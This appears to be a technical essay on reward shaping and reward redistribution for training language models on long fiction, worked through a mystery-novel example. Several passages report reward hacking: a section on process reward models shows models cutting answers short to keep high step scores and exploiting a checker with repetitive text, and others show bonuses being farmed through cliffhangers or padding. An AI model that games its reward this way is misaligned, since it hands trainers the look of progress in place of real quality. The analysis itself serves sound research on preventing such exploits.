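Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper of the same title, found a general way to avoid the cyclist's problem. Give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and make the shaping reward the change in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, the cyclist gains as much by approaching the goal as it loses by retreating, so a full circle earns nothing. Their theorem is that with a shaping reward of this form, the optimal policies are the same as without it. The potential can be any function of the state, even a silly one.

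For a novel, the proof takes one line. Let $\gamma = 1$, let $s_1$ be the prompt, and let $s_{T+1}$ be the finished book. The potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

If the finished book has a potential of zero, its total reward is $R - \Phi(s_1)$. Every book written for the same prompt loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_1)$, so shaping doesn't change the ranking of the books or of the policies that might write them. Klassen points out that the same relation holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. A policy whose books average 0.3 points below the best possible still averages 0.3 points below it after shaping.

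### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The "if" in that proof matters. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for any task that stops after $N$ steps, the shaped return is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $U$ is the original return, $s_0$ is the start and $s_N$ is the state in which the task ends. The last term is the same whatever the agent does, but $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on which ending the agent reaches. In his counterexample, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000 and 110, so the agent prefers the worthless ending. The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

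The model can reach a given prefix in only one way, by writing exactly those tokens, so any bonus that depends only on the text is already a difference of potentials. The potential $\Phi$ is the sum of the bonuses so far. Whether the bonus changes the goal therefore depends only on whether $\Phi$ meets the terminal condition when the text ends. In the cliffhanger example, $\Phi$ is 0.1 times the number of cliffhangers in the draft.

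| | Rated 6, with 30 cliffhangers | Rated 8, with five cliffhangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonuses during the book | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Total if the potential stays as it is at the end | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Change when the potential drops to zero at the end | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Total if the potential drops to zero at the end | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The cliffhanger bonus is therefore safe if the trainer takes it back when the text ends. The model gets 0.1 points at the end of each suitable chapter and loses all of these points when it generates the end-of-text token. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the final shaping *reward* to zero, but he found that this doesn't solve the problem. In the mystery, it would cancel the deduction and leave the model with its 3 points. The trainer also has to deduct the bonuses when it cuts off a draft at a length limit, or else the model could keep them by never finishing.

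A potential that isn't zero at the end does no harm if it only repeats the final score. In *Robusta*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a program to choose input features for a classifier and used the classifier's current score as the potential. If a mystery's potential at the end equaled its rating $R$, the book's total would be $2R - \Phi(s_1)$, which ranks all books correctly.

In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) trains a small network to supply shaping rewards for a language model. Chu argues in a proof sketch that the optimal policy stays the same because the added reward depends only on the initial and final states. But the final state is the finished response, which the policy chooses, so the added reward can still change which policy is optimal.

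Chu's experiments mostly use GRPO. A shaping reward that met the terminal condition would add the same amount to every response in the group, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group's average. Yet the method won 90.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, compared with 84.3% for GRPO alone. The gain presumably came from changing what the model was rewarded for. The new objective may well be better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

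### Bonuses outside the theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that the potential form is necessary, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). Any shaping reward of another form makes a suboptimal policy look best in at least one task, though not necessarily in all.

Suppose the model gets a one-time bonus of 0.5 for planting the clue, and nothing takes it back at the end. The expected total reward rises from 6 to 6.5 for a book with only the clue, and from 8 to 8.5 for a book with the clue and the solution. Books without the clue stay at 6 and 5, so the best combination is the same as before. But if readers rated the best book without a clue 8.2, the same bonus would put the book with the clue and the solution ahead, at 8.5, even though readers rated it only 8.

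*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) interprets the 1999 result as applying when we know nothing about how actions lead to new states, and extends it to some cases of partial knowledge. With text, we know exactly how actions lead to new states but not how readers will rate the finished novels. Then, with no discounting, a shaping reward is safe for every possible set of ratings only if all finished novels for a prompt receive the same total bonus. If two novels received different totals, readers might slightly prefer the one with the smaller bonus, and shaping would reverse their order.

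A trainer who knows something about the ratings has more freedom in choosing extra rewards. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has safe shaping rewards that no potential meeting their version of the terminal condition can produce. The clue bonus is a small example.

### A potential acts as a baseline

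Suppose a trainer weights each token by its full reward-to-go, without discounting, and the potential is zero at the end. The shaping rewards from step $t$ onward add up to $0 - \Phi(s_t)$, so

$$G'_t = R - \Phi(s_t).$$

This is the original rating minus a baseline that depends only on the prefix. Such a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so a safe shaping reward can't make the model learn faster on average and can only change how noisy the update is.

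The best potential is therefore close to the best baseline, which is the value function $V^\pi$. With $V^\pi$ as the potential, the shaping reward for each token before the last equals that token's advantage. The cliffhanger count would be a poor potential because it is a weak predictor of the rating. A good safe shaping reward for novels would require a good critic, which is hard to train.

Shaping can speed up learning more directly when the algorithm doesn't look all the way to the end. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this in a grid where an agent had to collect numbered flags in order. They used a rough estimate of the remaining steps as the potential and reported that shaping substantially reduced learning time. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains such gains as a head start on the value function, because a learner that receives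 potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with its value estimates set to the potential.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function $V^*$, the expected rating if the best possible writer finished the draft. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) notes that with this potential the optimal value after shaping is zero in every state, and argues that this makes credit assignment as efficient as possible. In the mystery, $V^*$ is 8 before the choice in chapter 2, 8 after planting the clue and 6 after leaving it out. Planting the clue therefore earns 0 and leaving it out earns −2 immediately, even if the current model later uses only one in ten of the clues it plants. If the potential were the current model's own value function, the rewards for the two choices would differ by only 0.3.

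That would be useful for a model that hasn't yet learned to write the solution. But the advantage disappears if the trainer adds up all the later rewards. A book that includes the clue but never uses it loses its 2 points in chapter 29 and ends up with the same total as a book without the clue. To benefit, the trainer has to count only the rewards a short way ahead and rely on the potential to estimate the rest, but nobody has $V^*$ for novels.

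GAE makes the same tradeoff. If the potential is the critic's prediction, the shaped reward at each step is the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$, and lowering $\lambda$ makes the estimate rely more on the potential. Adding a second, hand-designed potential $\Phi$ changes nothing once the critic is exact, because the critic's prediction for each state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, which cancels the change in reward.

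### The route to the optimum

The theorem compares only the best policies, so it doesn't guarantee that a limited training run will reach one or that a safe bonus will help during training.

In the cliffhanger loan example with $\lambda = 0.95$ per token, the 0.1 points for ending chapter 1 on a cliffhanger arrive immediately, but the repayment comes at the end of the book, where its weight is effectively zero. An accurate critic would lower its prediction by 0.1 points as soon as the cliffhanger appeared, cancelling the bonus. Until the critic learns to do this, training pushes the model towards cliffhangers, much as the unsafe bonus would. A large repayment could also teach the model to put off ending the book.

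Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, guard against a similar problem with simulated robots. They have a small model compare pairs of images and learn a potential from its preferences. The potential is zero at the end and never more than 0.9, while reaching the goal earns 1, so finishing always brings a net gain. They argue that errors in the comparisons reduce how much the potential speeds up training but don't make the final policy worse. This is a good reason to prefer a potential when the judge is unreliable, provided training runs long enough to correct its mistakes.

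Forbes and colleagues found that making a bonus safe can greatly hurt an agent's performance. They added a standard bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an agent can play for a long time without scoring. This bonus can distort play, since agents that receive it tend to seek out danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls". But three existing methods of making the bonus safe all did worse than the unmodified bonus. One of them gives the bonuses during the game and subtracts them all at the last step, like the cliffhanger loan.

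Their alternative, ADOPS, uses critics to estimate the future score and the future bonuses separately. It changes a bonus only where the bonus would alter which action is best. If a cliffhanger lowered the expected rating by 0.05 and later bonuses were the same either way, ADOPS would cut the bonus of 0.1 to just under 0.05. It outperformed the unmodified bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. However, a critic for novels may not even detect the glove, and ADOPS would need one that could detect a difference of 0.05 rating points at the end of a chapter.

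### Potentials that depend on the action or change during training

Advice is often about what to do next, so a potential can depend on the action as well as the state. But if the potential $\Phi(s_t, a_t)$ depends on the chosen token, the reward-to-go becomes $R - \Phi(s_t, a_t)$, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the choice being evaluated. Suppose the potential is correctly 0.3 points higher for planting the clue than for leaving it out. Shaping cancels that difference, so the two choices get the same credit on average. The agent therefore has to add the potential back when it compares actions.

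Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in a published method that learned an action-dependent potential from arbitrary advice while the agent trained. The method's proof claimed that no correction was necessary if the potential started at zero. They showed that this is false and that bad advice can lead the agent to a worse policy. (Harutyunyan, who led the original work, is a coauthor.) Adding the correct term restored the guarantee, but then even good advice no longer sped up learning.

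A potential that changes during training can also be safe, but only if the successive values still cancel. Suppose a judge gives the draft a potential of 3 at the end of chapter 10. If the trainer then updates the judge before calculating the reward for chapter 11, and the new judge gives the same draft 2.5, the book's total reward rises by half a point even though the draft hasn't changed. The simplest precaution is to keep the judge fixed while scoring a batch of books. Müller and Kudenko recalculate the stored shaping rewards each time they retrain the potential.

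*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods with changing rewards. According to the review, how fast the rewards can change without destabilising the learner is an open question. The review also examines how reward normalisation affects the guarantees, which is relevant to GRPO because it divides by the spread of each group's scores.

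### When models exploited rewards for single steps

In mathematics, feedback during an answer often comes from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on human judgements of whether individual steps were correct, then used its scores to train three language models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When they added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed almost at once.

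In one of their examples, the model's answer had three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later ones. The three thinking steps received +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and the solution steps each received between −0.17 and −1.24. The solution as a whole added −0.17 to the total, so the model would have scored higher by stopping after the thinking. Models trained this way learned to stop there. Cheng and colleagues also saw models cut their answers to a single step, or to none.

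Their remedy is to value an answer by its *worst* step. In practice, they multiply each step's score $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for low scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i.$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. Every step up to and including that one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get zero. The model can no longer raise the total by padding the text with high-scoring steps.

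With this change, training on step scores alone matched training on right-or-wrong final answers in about 30% as many training steps. Adding checked final answers for 10% of the problems produced the best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks. Long, repetitive answers that the checker wrongly accepted could still ruin a run within five updates.

The minimum is not a potential-based reward, and it replaces the original goal with a new one. The new goal suits mathematics, where a single wrong step can spoil a proof, but a novel with one dull chapter may still deserve an 8. If chapter 29 is the worst chapter because the glove appears without any setup, chapters 2 and 17 get the same blame.

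Another option is to reward the change in a score from one step to the next. Setlur and colleagues do this with the chance of a correct answer, and Tao and colleagues with the probability of a known answer. Suppose a judge scores the mystery from 1 to 10 after each of its 30 chapters. The scores could add up to 300, which would far outweigh the reader's rating. If the model is rewarded for the changes instead, the total is the last score minus the first, which is at most 9 however many chapters the book has. That limits what the model can gain by pleasing the judge, but only a potential of zero at the end removes the gain entirely. Müller and Kudenko make this criticism of an earlier method that used score differences and could therefore learn suboptimal policies.

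These failures were measured in mathematics, where an independent check of the final answer can expose them. Rewards on whole texts have also produced bad habits in general writing, such as the stock openings of LongWriter-Zero. A per-chapter bonus would give a model many more chances to collect the same easy reward.

### The case for accepting some distortion

A biased reward may still be better than a correct one that the model can't learn from. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for simple simulated tasks and revise them after short test runs. In one task, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time with only the final reward and 97.6% of the time with the revised shaping rewards, which were not guaranteed to preserve the optimum.

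Shaping did not help on every task. When agents had to cross a gap in lava, they succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping, 38.2% with the first version of the shaping rewards, and 54.4% with the revised version, although results varied widely between runs. Agents already reached the goal fairly often without shaping, so they had less to gain from extra guidance.

The mystery has the same structure as the key and the door. In the earlier idealised calculation, where the clue and the solution each start at 10%, training on ratings alone lowers the solution's probability to about 2.5% before it recovers. A one-time bonus of 0.5 for planting the clue makes planting it worth 0.8 points instead of 0.3. The clue then becomes common sooner, and the solution's probability falls only to about 6.5%.

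If the trainer subtracted the bonus at the end of the book, the average update would be the same as with no bonus, and the solution would again fall to 2.5%. The unsafe bonus helps here because it changes the objective. It happens not to change which book is best, but the trainer can know this only by already knowing what readers like.

Those who accept the risk can still limit it, for example by fading out the advice, as Behboudian and colleagues propose. Their method, PIES, starts with the advice at full strength and reduces it by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero, so the last part of training uses only the original reward. In their experiments, PIES sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent still learned the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. The bonus for the clue could start at 0.5 and shrink by 0.0005 after every book, reaching zero after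 1,000 books.

Fading out the bonus works only if the model can still change its habits afterwards. Forbes and colleagues note that enough training has to remain once the bonus is gone. If the model ends 99.9% of its chapters on a cliffhanger by then, it would write a quieter ending in only about 3% of its books, and would take a long time to learn that readers prefer fewer cliffhangers.

The trainer can also cap the total bonus for a single book. Wang and colleagues point out that per-step bonuses favour longer episodes, whereas a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, though it may still change which outcome the agent prefers. The table compares some ways of limiting the cliffhanger bonus.

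| Reward added to the rating | Rated 6, with 30 cliffhangers | Rated 8, with five cliffhangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 for every cliffhanger | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.05 for every cliffhanger, halfway through fading | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| 0.1 for each of the first five cliffhangers | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| The lowest bonus of any chapter | 6.1 | 8.0 |

In this example, the better book ranks first under all three limits. The cap of five is the easiest to justify in general, because the book with the highest total is then never more than half a point worse than the best one.

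Finally, the trainer can track the bonus and the rating separately. Wang and colleagues flag a reward as suspicious when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent completes the task less than 20% of the time. A similar check in whole-book training would need no extra ratings, since every novel already gets one. If the bonuses rise over several hundred books while the average rating stays flat or falls, the model has probably learned to collect the bonus without writing better novels.

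## Dividing the final score among passages

A bonus for cliffhangers can change the goal because it adds points that no reader awarded. Reward redistribution adds nothing. It divides the rating $R$ into shares $r_1, \dots, r_T$, one for each token or passage, so that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = R.$$

If readers rate the mystery 8, the shares of its 30 chapters add up to 8, and a chapter that hurt the book can have a negative share. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that dividing the reward this way leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because each book's total stays the same.

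That theorem is about whole-book totals. Most training methods credit a choice only with the rewards that follow it, so some ways of dividing the score favour worse books. Whether this happens depends on how the trainer calculates the shares.

### Changes in a predicted score

RUDDER trains a network on finished episodes to predict the final score at every step. Let $g_t$ be the prediction after $t$ tokens. Each token's share is the change in the prediction, and a last payment after the end of the text covers whatever the network got wrong:

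$$r_1 = g_1, \qquad r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad r_{T+1} = R - g_T.$$

The predictions in between cancel, so everything adds up to $R$.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a division optimal if the expected sum of all later shares is zero at every step. Each choice can then be judged by its own share alone, without passing reward back from the end of the episode. They prove that this happens exactly when each expected share equals the change in the action-value function $Q$ from one step to the next. For text, that change is the token's advantage, so RUDDER's ideal shares are the credits an accurate critic would give. In the earlier critic example, the clue gets 0.15 points, the solution gets 1.8, and the text before the clue gets the remaining 6.05.

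RUDDER's predictor is an LSTM, a network that reads one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Its consecutive predictions rely on the same memory, so their errors tend to cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If a network instead made a separate prediction from each state, it would make new errors each time, and every error would become a spurious reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call "explaining away". If a late state contains traces of an early event, the network can predict the score from the traces and ignore the event. In the mystery, the detective's speech in chapter 29 mentions the muddy glove, so a network could learn to recognise good books from the speech alone. RUDDER counters this by giving the network only the changes between consecutive states. This doesn't remove the traces in a novel, because each change is the next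 token and the speech still repeats information from chapter 2.

In one of the paper's artificial tasks, an agent makes 20 moves and only the first two matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. RUDDER learned this task exponentially faster than the potential-based shaping methods it was compared with. The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning on 32 games and slowed it on 20, and it raised the final score on 29 and lowered it on 23. The gains were largest in games with long delays, such as *Bowling*, where RUDDER assigned the credit to the actions that steered the ball.

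The LSTM processed the Atari games in chunks of 500 frames, and the paper lists very long sequences as a weakness. A chunk of 500 tokens would cover a tenth of one chapter.

### The reward model's attention

If a trained reward model supplies the rating, its internal calculations may already indicate which passages mattered. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use its attention weights. Before a transformer outputs a score, its last layer combines information from all the tokens, giving each a weight. Averaging these weights over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescaling them to sum to one gives a weight $\alpha_t$ for each token the model wrote. The shares are

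$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R \quad (t < T), \qquad r_T = \beta\,\alpha_T R + (1-\beta) R,$$

where $\beta$ sets how much of the score to divide. The method, Attention Based Credit, needs almost no extra computation.

If the sentence about the glove received 2% of the attention in a book rated 8, its share of the score at $\beta = 1$ would be 0.16 points. A clumsy confession that received 2% would get the same share. Attention weights are never negative, so every share has the same sign as the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

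They tested the method on short film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single replies in a dialogue. The figures are average rewards during training:

| Task | Policy model | Reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

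On film reviews, training with attention shares reached ordinary training's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. In dialogue, a judge model chose replies from the model trained with attention shares 69% of the time, but dividing the reward equally accounts for most of the improvement in reward. Spreading the reward out therefore seems to have helped more in dialogue than weighting it by attention.

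Chan and colleagues also lengthened the film reviews in four stages, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. Ordinary training became less stable as length increased and often lost a good policy it had already found, while every method that spread out the reward stayed stable. GAE is a likely explanation. With PPO's usual $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward at the end of a 25-token review reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.28, compared with about 0.0005 for a 150-token review. Dividing the reward puts part of it directly on the early tokens.

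RED, a method in Zhang's survey, also divides the score using the reward model's internal representations. It fits a linear regression to them to estimate each token's contribution, so a token's share can be negative.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, treat the passages of a text as the members and its score as the earnings. Add the passages one at a time, note how much the score changes when each one arrives, and average over every possible order. With $N$ passages and $v(S)$ as the score of a version that contains only the set of passages $S$, the share of passage $i$ is

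$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i)\big],$$

where $S_i$ is the set of passages that come before $i$ in that order.

For the clue and the solution there are only two orders. The book starts at 6 with neither passage and ends at 8 with both:

| Order of adding | Change from the clue | Change from the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clue, then solution | 6 → 6, or 0 | 6 → 8, or +2 |
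| Solution, then clue | 5 → 8, or +3 | 6 → 5, or −1 |
| **Average** | **+1.5** | **+0.5** |

The shares add up to the gain of 2. Crediting passages in the order they were written uses only the first row, so the clue gets 0 and the solution gets 2, which still adds up to 2. That seems to give the clue too little credit, since the solution would have ruined the ending without it.

But a fair share of a finished book's score can differ from the counterfactual credit of a choice. That credit was $3q$, where $q$ is the model's chance of building the solution on the clue, so it equals the Shapley value of 1.5 only at $q = 0.5$. The Shapley value gives equal weight to books with and without the solution, as though the model wrote the solution half the time.

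Calculating exact Shapley values requires scoring every combination of passages, and 30 chapters have $2^{30}$ combinations, or about 1.1 billion. Cao and colleagues therefore approximate Shapley values with Owen values, which arrange the passages in nested groups. To evaluate a passage, the method tries different subsets of that passage's group but includes or excludes each other group as a whole. The number of scores then grows quadratically with the number of passages instead of exponentially. For 30 chapters, a judge model would have to score on the order of 900 versions of the novel, and it might have to read 135 million tokens to divide one rating.

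Using larger units also reduces computation. Cao and colleagues use single tokens for very short texts, grammatical phrases for medium ones and sentences for longer ones. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and performance was similar, although they ran each version only once. Sentences would still be too small for a novel, because a quadratic method would need around 56 million scores if the mystery has 7,500 sentences.

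The split also depends on what replaces a removed passage. Cao and colleagues say that ideally the policy would write new text around the passages that are kept, but in practice they replace the missing passages with blank spaces. A mystery with a blank chapter 29 is very different from one with another ending. Suppose a judge gives 2 to any version in which that chapter is blank. The clue still gets 1.5, but the solution now gets 4.5, mostly for filling the gap.

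Shuyuan Zhang, a coauthor of SCAR, criticises earlier methods in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) because they score partial texts unlike those the reward model was trained on, and says that SCAR solves this problem. It's hard to see how, since SCAR scores texts full of blanks, which are also unlike the training texts. The SCAR paper itself lists the method's need for meaningful scores of partial texts as a limitation.

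SCAR did well on the short texts in its tests. These are average reward scores on held-out prompts:

| Task | Length in tokens | Reward at the end | Equal shares | SCAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | 16–24 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 53 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 8–256 | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Judge models also rated SCAR's output above that of ordinary training for 61% of summaries and 56% of replies to instructions, and above that of attention shares for 60% and 55%. A 61% win rate is fairly modest for summaries whose reward score rose from 1.60 to 4.35, so some of that rise may be specific to the reward model.

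### How the right total can reward the wrong choice

Suppose the last choice in a novel is between endings A and B. Readers would rate the book 8 with A and 7 with B. A method that reads the whole finished book then divides each rating as follows:

| Ending | Final rating | Share of the earlier chapters | Reward-to-go at the last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 5 |

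Each row adds up to the correct rating. But a learner that uses reward-to-go compares 3 with 5 and learns to write B, the worse ending. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because the draft before both endings is the same, so the baseline is too.

Leaving out earlier rewards is normally harmless because a choice can't affect them. But in this division, writing B instead of A takes 3 points away from chapters that are already finished, and the learner ignores that loss.

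If the learner also counts the earlier shares, every token receives the full $R$, as it would under equal credit. Redistribution therefore affects training only when the learner ignores some shares or gives them less weight.

Exact Shapley values can produce the same reversal. Suppose that in the mystery, a solution based on a glove nobody has seen lowers the rating to 3 instead of 5. In the book with both passages, the clue's share is then $(0 + 5)/2 = 2.5$ and the solution's is $(-3 + 2)/2 = -0.5$. If a draft already contains the clue, and the other 6 points are divided the same way with or without the solution, writing the solution gets a credit of −0.5 and leaving it out gets 0. The learner therefore learns to leave the solution out, and its books are rated 6 instead of 8. With the original numbers, the solution gets +0.5, which has the right sign but is only a quarter of the 2 points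 it adds to the draft.

Dividing the final rating equally among chapters can reward padding. Suppose a draft has reached the end of chapter 29. If one more chapter completes the book and it is rated 8, that chapter's share is 8/30, or about 0.27. If eleven more chapters pad the book to 40 and it is rated 6, their shares total 11 × 6/40, or 1.65. Training on reward-to-go, the sum of the shares still to come, therefore favors padding even though the longer book is rated lower.

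Dividing only part of the score reduces the danger. If the method divides a fraction $\beta$ of the rating among passages and assigns the rest at the end, the reward-to-go is $8 - 5\beta$ for A and $7 - 2\beta$ for B, so A's remains higher as long as $\beta$ is below one third. Cao and colleagues divided 80% of the score on two of their tasks and all of it on summaries.

### Shares that later chapters can't change

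The remedy is to require that each passage's share depend only on the text up to and including that passage. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a condition for a correct policy gradient. The reward-to-go is

$$G_t = R - \sum_{k<t} r_k,$$

and under the condition, the prefix $s_t$ determines every share in the sum. The sum is then a baseline, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. In the example, if the earlier chapters have earned 5 points before the last choice, they keep those 5 points under either ending. A then receives 3 and B receives 2.

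The condition protects the learner even if the division is arbitrary. Suppose planting the clue earns $x$ points. The points must add up to 2 with the solution and 0 without it, so the solution must earn $2 - x$ and leaving it out must earn $-x$. Including the solution therefore earns 2 points more than leaving it out, whatever $x$ is. The Shapley division breaks the condition because the clue earns 1.5 if chapter 29 uses it and 0 if it doesn't.

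Such a division is a form of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the sum of the shares assigned so far. It matters most when $\lambda$ is below 1, because a reward given at the glove passage reaches that passage's tokens at full weight.

RUDDER's prediction differences meet the condition, since each prediction uses only what has happened so far and the correction comes after the last step. Spreading that correction over the whole book would break the condition, because nobody knows its size until readers have rated the ending. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two other ways of calculating shares, both of which use later parts of the episode, but preferred differences because the alternatives can have high variance. Their appendix calls the condition "causal" and says that a non-causal redistribution can't be used directly to select an action. But their main theorem doesn't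 require the condition, and their claim that even non-optimal redistributions "ensure correct learning" is too broad for a learner that uses reward-to-go.

SCAR doesn't meet the condition, because each share depends on the entire text. The proof in its appendix refers to potential-based shaping but never constructs a potential from the prefix. It shows only that each text's shares add up to its original score, which is also true of endings A and B.

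Attention Based Credit doesn't meet it either. Its proof does propose a potential for each unfinished text, namely the final score multiplied by the attention paid to the tokens so far:

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) = R \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_i.$$

The increase in $\Phi$ from one token to the next equals the token's share $\alpha_t R$ only if adding the token leaves the final score and all the earlier attention weights unchanged. But the score and weights depend on the finished text. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the prefix determines the finished text, and the equality holds as long as the model follows that path. A different token leads to a different ending, with a new score and new weights throughout. The learner has to compare different tokens to find the best choice, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

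Chan and colleagues suggest taking expectations when the model samples its tokens. The expected version of $\Phi$ would be a genuine potential, but its change at each step would include revisions to all the earlier shares, and their formula omits those revisions. They also say in their appendix that the proposition fails at $\beta = 1$, where their film-review results seem to have been best. The totals are still right at $\beta = 1$, so the best texts still score highest. But the proposition doesn't establish, at any $\beta$ above zero, that a learner using reward-to-go will find them. The experiments still show higher rewards, so on short texts the faster learning may have outweighed any distortion.

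Shares that meet the condition can come from a network that reads from left to right. Liu, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer to produce shares $\hat{r}_t$ from the episode so far, by minimising

$$\Big(\sum_t \hat{r}_t - R\Big)^2$$

over finished episodes. If the shares add up to 7.4 and the actual rating is 8, the missing 0.6 goes into the credit of every step, which removes the bias from the poor fit. They tested this on simulated robots that received one score at the end of each episode. One walking robot reached 3,217, compared with 266 for PPO on the final score alone, and a hopping robot reached 1,462 compared with 437.

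*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a variant that reduces computation by fitting the final score using a random subset of the steps. This would make a long novel easier to process, but a sample of 1,000 tokens out of 150,000 would entirely miss a forty-token clue about three quarters of the time.

### Longer texts

*RREDCoT* (2026) has applied redistribution to the longest responses so far. It divides the reward among segments of a mathematical reasoning trace and reports improvements with answers of up to 25,000 tokens, the length of five chapters of the mystery. The segment rewards must add up to the original total. The paper criticises several GRPO variants that reweight tokens without meeting its conditions, because they change the optimal policy.

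Reweighting can also distort credit even when it preserves the total. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) multiplies each token's credit by a weight based on its relevance to the reward. The weights average one over each response, so the response's total credit stays the same. Suppose a choice leads equally often to a credit of +3 and a credit of −1, for an average of +1. If its weight is 0.5 when the credit is +3 and 2 when the credit is −1, the average becomes −0.25, and training discourages a good choice. The paper tests its method on writing database queries, where it may be clearer which tokens a reward concerns.

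*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) provides more protection against estimation errors. It divides the reward for a single reasoning step among the step's tokens, giving each the same base amount and using the estimated influences only to adjust it. A trainer could do the same with a novel, giving each chapter mostly equal credit with a small adjustment, so a bad estimate for chapter 2 would do limited damage.

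None of the experiments with RUDDER, attention shares or SCAR included fiction, and the last two look difficult to scale up. In Cao and colleagues' example of a one-sentence film review, Attention Based Credit gave much of the reward to the final full stop and almost none to the important early words. If a reward model for novels also concentrated its attention near the end, the glove would get almost nothing. SCAR could use chapters as its units, but it would still have to score hundreds of versions with chapters missing.

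RUDDER's approach adapts more easily. The trainer could reward each chapter by the change in the predicted rating, then correct for any difference from the actual rating once readers rate the book, which meets the condition. This is nearly the same as using a critic at chapter ends, so the clue gets its 0.15 directly only if the predictor accounts for the glove when it appears in chapter 2.

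## How Re3 and DOC write from an outline

In the mystery, 130,000 tokens separate the muddy glove from the solution, but in a one-page outline they might be ten lines apart. Anyone can check that the outline includes both before the model starts writing chapter 1. Many story systems therefore have a planner, which writes the outline, and a drafter, which turns it into prose.

Two systems still serve as reference points for this approach. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) generated stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words from a three-point outline. *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) used a much more detailed outline for stories of about 3,500 words. Both systems limited the drafter to a window of 1,024 tokens, about a fifth of one chapter of the mystery, so it could never read most of its own story at once.

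Both systems use automatic scores to choose passages as they write. These scores are easy to confuse with rewards, but neither system learned from ratings of finished stories.

### Re3: plan, draft, rewrite, edit

Re3 (Recursive Reprompting and Revision) starts from a premise of a few sentences. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 adds a one-sentence setting, up to three characters with short descriptions, and a numbered outline. In the experiments, the system sampled outlines until one had exactly three points.

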